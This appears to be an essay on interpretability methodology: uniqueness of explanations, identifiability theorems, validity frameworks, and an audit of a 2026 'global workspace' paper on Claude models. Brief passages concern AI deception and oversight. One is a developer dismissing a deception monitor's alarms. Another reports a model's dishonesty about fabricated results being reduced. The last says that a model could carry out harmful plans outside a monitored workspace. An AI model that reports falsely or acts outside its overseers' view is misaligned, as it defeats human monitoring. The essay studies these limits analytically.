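Methods that disagree about details may agree on a coarser description. Hu and colleagues recommend looking for whatever stays the same across conditions. Their examples are the stable subspaces of sparse autoencoders, and circuits whose algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes while the components carrying it out changed. However, coarser descriptions also agree more by chance. Random lists of 26 and 24 of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads overlap by about 0.09. If we record only which of the 12 layers contain a listed head, the same lists overlap by about 0.83. A coarser claim therefore needs more agreement than chance would produce at that level of description, and it must still rule something out.

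A claim restricted to certain tasks or models needs a boundary that researchers can state before they test new cases. For example, it is reasonable to limit a claim about truth directions to simple factual statements in the middle layers, because anyone can check it on new statements of that kind. Testing many topics and then limiting the claim to the ones that worked is an abuse, because even a useless probe will do well on a few topics by luck.

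Researchers can safely report an operational result whenever someone else could repeat the procedure and get the same number. For example, "a linear probe classified 960 of 1,000 sentences correctly" remains true however disputes about representation are resolved. Researchers misuse this wording when they claim in a paper's title that the model knows the truth, then fall back on the operational result only when challenged.

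Researchers can reasonably give up a term when the instruments have all passed their controls, their results still agree no better than chance at any useful level of description, and the term doesn't help predict those results. Physicists eventually did this with caloric, the fluid that was supposed to make bodies hot. Researchers can abuse this option by replacing the term with a synonym that carries the same suggestion. A developer could also abuse it to avoid bad news, by declaring "deception" meaningless for a network whose monitor keeps raising alarms that predict false reports.

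For the two invented teams, the right response depends on the controls. If the deletion procedure fails to detect a direction that is known to matter, they should treat the procedure as faulty and keep the first team's result as an operational finding. If both instruments pass their controls, the teams should split the term and restrict the claim. They could then say that the activations carry information about whether short factual sentences are true, and that the model's judgements of those sentences don't depend on the probe's direction.

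### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Some disagreements survive these checks because two explanations can pass every test researchers set. Méloux and colleagues found about 45,500 interpreted circuits for one tiny network. They count two explanations as conflicting only if both explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification, but either propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. By this definition, an account of a network's algorithm doesn't conflict with an account of its individual neurons.

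The best argument for uniqueness is that an explanation should describe what happened inside the network, and only one thing happened. Suppose a model wrongly judges a bridge to be safe. One explanation locates the error in layer 10 and another in layer 20. Both may predict all the model's current answers, but they imply different repairs. Méloux and colleagues also point to psychological research showing that people prefer a single coherent explanation and feel they haven't understood something if they have several incompatible ones. This preference may explain why researchers expect uniqueness, but it isn't evidence that a network's behavior has only one valid explanation.

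On the pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues interpret the dispute over subspace patching this way. Makelov and his co-authors objected that a patch can work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, and Wu's team replied in part that the resulting explanation still allowed prediction and manipulation. Stating the goal of the explanation probably resolves only part of this debate, although Méloux and colleagues say it resolves the debate. Whether the model normally uses the pathway is still a factual question, and anyone investigating a mistake the model makes in normal operation needs the answer.

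Joshi and colleagues object that prediction and control often fail outside the tested cases. For instance, some edits to a model's knowledge stop working when someone rephrases the prompt. A pragmatist can reply that researchers should test rephrased prompts too. They should, but nobody can test every prompt that a widely used model will receive, so a developer also needs some reason to expect the results to hold for untested prompts.

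Pluralists hold that several descriptions can be true at once. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions. The black/white and mine/yours descriptions of Othello-GPT's board are a similar case, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between them.

Pluralism is less plausible when no such translation exists. Suppose two neurons, u and v, always have the same value in ordinary runs, 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one. In one explanation the model answers by reading u, and in the other by reading v. Both predict every ordinary answer. If changing v alone never alters the answer and changing u alone always does, the second explanation is false. If the model needs only one of the two neurons and either will do, each explanation is incomplete.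 It therefore seems reasonable to require that explanations be unique up to translation. Two explanations can both be accepted if they predict the same result for every intervention, but if their predictions differ for one, researchers should run that intervention.

Researchers can also rule out some rival explanations by adding criteria. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and they doubt that one extra component is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They think it more promising to require an explanation to account for all of the network's states, including by giving a causal reason for ignoring whatever it leaves out.

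### What theorems about agreement guarantee

Identifiability theorems describe a limited kind of uniqueness, in which the remaining answers differ only in ways that no available test can detect. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them won't tell them apart, but a magnet will. Whether two answers count as the same therefore depends on which tests are available.

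Without further assumptions, a good fit may guarantee very little. Suppose an autoencoder compresses each activation to two numbers, one for speech and one for music, and reconstructs the activation perfectly. A second autoencoder could rotate the pair by 45 degrees and rotate it back before decoding. Its reconstructions would be identical, but each of its numbers would mix speech with music. We can't tell from reconstruction error which version is right, and a sparsity penalty may favour the wrong one, as it did with the coloured shapes.

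Better data can help. Joshi and colleagues describe an autoencoder trained on pairs of examples that differ in some of their concepts. A theorem guarantees that it recovers the concepts that varied, up to order and scale. But the method can't separate sentiment from topic if every pair that changes a text's sentiment also changes its topic. How strong a guarantee researchers need depends on the task. A linear classifier works equally well after an invertible linear mixing of the coordinates, because its weights can undo the mixing. Steering requires at least the right subspace, and editing a single item of knowledge requires the individual coordinates.

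John Wentworth and David Lorell approach agreement from another direction in *Natural Latents* (2025). They imagine two agents that make the same predictions about the world but explain them with different internal variables, and ask when one agent's variable must be a function of the other's. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of what both agents observe, A a variable in the first agent's model, and B a variable in the second's. The theorem needs two conditions:

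- Mediation: once you know A, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂.
- Redundancy: you can work out B from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

If X₁ and X₂ are independent once A is known, and B can be calculated from either one alone, then anyone who knows A can work out B. Given A, the calculation from X₁ is independent of the calculation from X₂. But the two must always give the same result, and independent quantities can do that only if neither varies, so B has a single value once A is known.

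For example, suppose someone picks one of two coins, which land heads 20% and 80% of the time, and flips it 2,000 times. Let X₁ be the first 1,000 flips and X₂ the rest. The two halves are independent given which coin was picked, and either half is almost certain to reveal the coin. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. If another agent's variable also makes the halves independent, it must in effect identify the coin too. If both agents' variables are natural latents, each can be translated into the other.

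The conditions can also hold approximately. If X₁ and X₂ share at most 0.02 bits of information once A is known, and knowing either X₁ or X₂ alone leaves at most 0.01 bits of uncertainty about B, then knowing A leaves at most 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.04 bits of uncertainty about B.

To apply the theorem to two dictionaries learned from one network, researchers could let X₁ and X₂ be two groups of neurons. They would have to show that the first dictionary's features account for nearly all the dependence between the groups, and that the second dictionary's feature can be read from either group alone. The second condition, redundancy, would fail if the network stored truth in only one group. Even when both conditions hold, the translation may be too complicated for a linear probe to find, and the theorem doesn't establish whether the network uses the variable. The theorem also assumes that both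 agents make the same predictions, which is only roughly true of two separately trained language models.

### Four proposals for judging claims

The theorems depend on assumptions that researchers can rarely confirm for a real network, so several groups have proposed rules for what to claim. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to ask how much a result depends on how it was measured, and they offer five principles. Under these principles, researchers should treat the choice of neuron, feature or circuit as a hypothesis, distinguish information that is present from information that is used, and distinguish a part's relevance from its role. They should then work out how the roles depend on one another, look for what stays invariant, and revisit the original choice if necessary.

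The principle about how roles depend on one another is the least familiar. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment on mice preparing to move. When researchers briefly silenced one side of a motor area, its preparatory activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover before the movement was due. The two sides therefore seem to be partly redundant, and each can restore the other. The researchers would have missed this if they had silenced only one side at a time.

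By following these principles, the first invented team would have caught its step from "recoverable" to "represents", and adopting them takes no extra work. But they include no thresholds and no rule for when to stop, so two laboratories could follow all of them and still disagree about whether a claim had passed.

Mechanistic Validity, a 2026 website, is much more specific. It covers claims that a particular component of a model carries out a particular computation. Its page *The Five Validity Types* lists 27 criteria in five groups, which cover whether the concept is coherent, the instrument is trustworthy, the causal evidence is sound, the result generalizes and the wording is justified. In this framework, a claim is only as strong as its weakest group. The site's overview and its pages on the five types and on invariance name no author and mention no peer review, so readers have to judge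 the framework by its arguments.

Applying the framework would have caught several of the errors described in earlier sections. One of its examples is an alignment score of 0.48, which is much less impressive given that random vectors score 0.44. Following the framework takes a great deal of work, and according to the site, no published paper in the field has reached its top grade.

Some of its tests also need correcting. Its page on invariance compares a measure's scores across sentence templates and passes the measure if the difference isn't statistically significant. Suppose a circuit's faithfulness averages 0.85 on one template and 0.75 on another, with a standard deviation of 0.15 on each. With 10 prompts per template the difference isn't significant (p is about 0.15), so the measure passes, but with 100 it fails. A measure is therefore more likely to pass when the sample is small. The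 test can also fail a good measure, because measurement invariance doesn't require equal scores and the circuit may really work less well on one template.

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) takes a more mathematical approach, borrowed from program analysis. Its axioms define an interpretation as a description that approximately matches what the network computes, both part by part and as a whole. An explanation that predicts the right answers from the wrong intermediate steps would fail this test. However, approximation errors can add up. If each of 30 steps is wrong on 1% of inputs, the whole description could be wrong on as many as 30%.

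Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a well-known earlier study and to a transformer trained on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of two-part "either/or" conditions can all be true at once. Both the network and the description have to be precise enough to compare step by step. That is realistic for a model that solves one logical problem but would be very hard to achieve for a language model's belief about a bridge.

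The least demanding proposal would only require researchers to disclose their assumptions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) want researchers to state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and to name the strategy that supports it. In a numbered section, researchers should also list their assumptions, test each one or say what would count against it, and explain how their conclusions would change if it failed. For the indirect-object circuit, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every relevant route and that patching doesn't activate an otherwise unused route.

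This wouldn't have prevented the illusions that Makelov and his co-authors described, but readers would have known where to look for them. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate and ask reviewers to distinguish substantive assumptions from empty ones.

To show that the rule is needed, Lin and Liu read ten papers. None had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed them partly and four not at all. Five papers presented a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three more did so with caveats. Lin and Liu selected the papers deliberately and only one person coded them, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. At least one of their descriptions is also doubtful, since they mention 10 attention heads for the indirect-object study, whose circuit has 26.

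In a second audit, two coders examined 30 papers and again found no section on assumptions, a result that Lin and Liu call robust. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they would almost certainly have missed any such section in the main text. They judged that between 19 and 26 of the papers substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how disagreements between the coders were settled.

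The coders agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Their kappa was only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu argue that this ambiguity strengthens their case, because clear disclosure would be easy to recognise. But high agreement that disclosure was missing would presumably have strengthened it too, so the low agreement is better read as a sign that their measure of disclosure is unreliable.

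Joshi and colleagues ran a related pilot study on 186 claims from 50 papers. They sorted claims and evidence into three levels: associations, the effects of interventions, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Roughly half the claims could be read as asserting a higher level than their evidence supported, and verbs such as "encodes" were a common cause. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable experiments. Neither study proves that new rules would improve research, but Lin and Liu's list is short enough to be worth trying, and the other proposals help to decide what it should include.

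### An audit of the global-workspace claim

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recently published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). The paper is a good test case because "global workspace" is a major theoretical term, taken from a theory of consciousness. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes run in the brain in parallel and outside awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, where many of these processes can access it.

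The measuring instrument is a new one, the Jacobian lens. For every token in the model's vocabulary, it finds a direction in a layer's activations that tends to make the model say that token, either immediately or later in the text. It does this by calculating

J = average of (change in a final activation) / (small change in this layer's activation)

over 1,000 passages of text, and over every later position in each passage. J is a table with one entry for each pair of activation entries. Combining it with the model's own final step, which turns activations into scores for tokens, gives the directions. If raising one entry of the activation by 0.1 raises the score for "spider" by 0.3 on average, that entry of the spider direction is 3. The J-space consists of the activations that a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can build with positive weights.

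Most of the experiments swap the coordinates of two concepts in an activation. If the coordinate is 4 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", the swap makes them 1 and 4, and the rest of the activation stays the same. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8 before the swap and 6 afterwards, although neither animal appeared in the prompt. On 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the answer for the swapped-in concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

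#### How good are the controls?

The main control tests whether directions outside the J-space would work as well. Gurnee and colleagues built representations of concepts without using the lens, then split each one into a part inside the J-space and a larger part outside it. They swapped each part separately. In some runs they also clamped the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values.

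| Test | Swap inside the J-space | Swap outside it | Swap outside it, with clamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item the model had thought of | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Answering a two-step question | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The naming result is weaker evidence than it looks. The lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output, so finding such an effect is expected. The clamp, as described, also covers every layer, including the last few, where a word's lens direction is almost the direction that makes the model output that word. Holding it fixed there would block the report however the information had reached those layers.

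The two-step result largely avoids both problems. Swapping in "ant" changes the answer to "6", a different word from the one inserted. Swapping the intermediate concept also took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth, so the "ant" direction is unlikely to have simply contained the answer. Gurnee and colleagues calculated the lens from general text, so no search had adjusted it to make these swaps succeed. Methods that align networks with chosen algorithms lack this safeguard.

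Two older lenses give different readings. The logit lens applies the model's final step directly to earlier layers, and the tuned lens trains a map for each layer to predict the final output. On a question whose answer depends on Mars being red, the Jacobian lens showed "Mars" before "red", while the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model. Gurnee and colleagues prefer the Jacobian lens because it recovered known intermediate concepts more often in all six sets of prompts, and because deleting its directions changed the output about twice as much on two-step questions. But the tuned lens was the best at predicting the model's next output, so the two lenses measure different things.

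The most important claim is that only some tasks need the J-space. In 11 passages of text, the researchers replaced line lengths in the forties with lengths in the sixties at every position. When asked how long a line was, the model changed its answer, in one example from 46 to 65. But when it continued the text, it broke the lines where it would have without the edit. A similar test replaced "Spanish" with "French". The model then named the wrong language but still continued the passage in Spanish. The researchers edited only the question in that test, so the model could have taken the language directly from the unedited passage.

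Gurnee and colleagues call the unaffected tasks "automatic". They suggest that independence from the J-space could serve as an operational definition of automatic processing in a language model. That would make "automatic tasks don't need the J-space" true by definition. They admit that they can't predict whether a given task will need the J-space. A better test would have other people sort new tasks into flexible and automatic ones before anyone ran the experiment.

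Failed swaps are also hard to interpret. When the researchers tried one kind of swap across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 attempts succeeded, or 101 at double strength. Swaps involving numbers did badly, perhaps because the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or because the lens has the wrong directions for them. Both explanations are plausible, but if researchers can choose either one after every failure, no failed swap will ever count as evidence against the workspace.

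#### What the word "workspace" adds

The finding is that a small set of directions linked to words has unusually wide effects. The borrowed term "workspace" adds the expectation that one set of representations has limited capacity and serves report, reasoning and many other purposes. The results partly support this. About 25 lens directions were active at a time, and they explained no more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

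The term also led to a new prediction, which is a point in its favour. If a model reasons with the same representations it uses to speak, training it in what it would say if interrupted should also change what it does when uninterrupted. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles when asked to stop and reflect. Its dishonesty score on a test about fabricated results fell from 0.25 to 0.07, though nobody asked it to reflect during the test. Deleting the lens directions for 176 ethics-related tokens raised the score back up to 0.22, while the same deletion had no effect on the original model. On a second test, about deception, deletion undid only part of the improvement and also worsened the original model's score.

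Gurnee and colleagues say that other parts of the theory don't carry over. They found no clearly separate specialised processes. In the brain, the workspace sends information back through loops, but a transformer has no loops within a single pass. Using a measurement that didn't involve the lens, they found that a mixture of two country names shifted sharply towards one or the other from about the layer where the J-space fills up. They are unsure whether this resembles the sudden "ignition" that the theory describes. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

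Readers may still infer a claim about consciousness. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a post for a general audience, opens with the brain activity that people can consciously access. Anthropic also invited outside commentaries, including *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. In its introduction to the commentaries, Anthropic credits their model with inspiring much of the work. They exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the paper's authors, and the paper changed partly in response. The exchange probably improved the paper, but it also means that agreement between the paper and the commentary is not independent confirmation.

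The claim can be worded at three strengths.

| Strength | Wording | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Swapping unspoken concepts along Jacobian-lens directions gave the matching answer to 70% of 50 two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5. | A repeat by another group |
| Functional | In the Claude models tested, a small set of directions linked to words carries concepts that the models use for reporting and reasoning in several tasks. Some other tasks don't depend on them. | Tasks sorted before testing, and a second way of finding the directions |
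| Theoretical | Language models have a global workspace. | Other families of models, and either evidence for the missing parts of the theory or a reason why a workspace doesn't need them |

The experiments support the functional wording, with some doubt about its last sentence. The paper's title makes the theoretical claim, although much of its text uses the more careful phrase "workspace-like" representations. Other groups can test the stronger claim because the researchers have released their code and an interactive version of the lens runs on open models.

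The choice of wording matters for safety. If every plan had to pass through a workspace that people could read, monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch a harmful one. Gurnee and colleagues explicitly decline to claim this, because a model might carry out a well-practised harmful behaviour without using the J-space.
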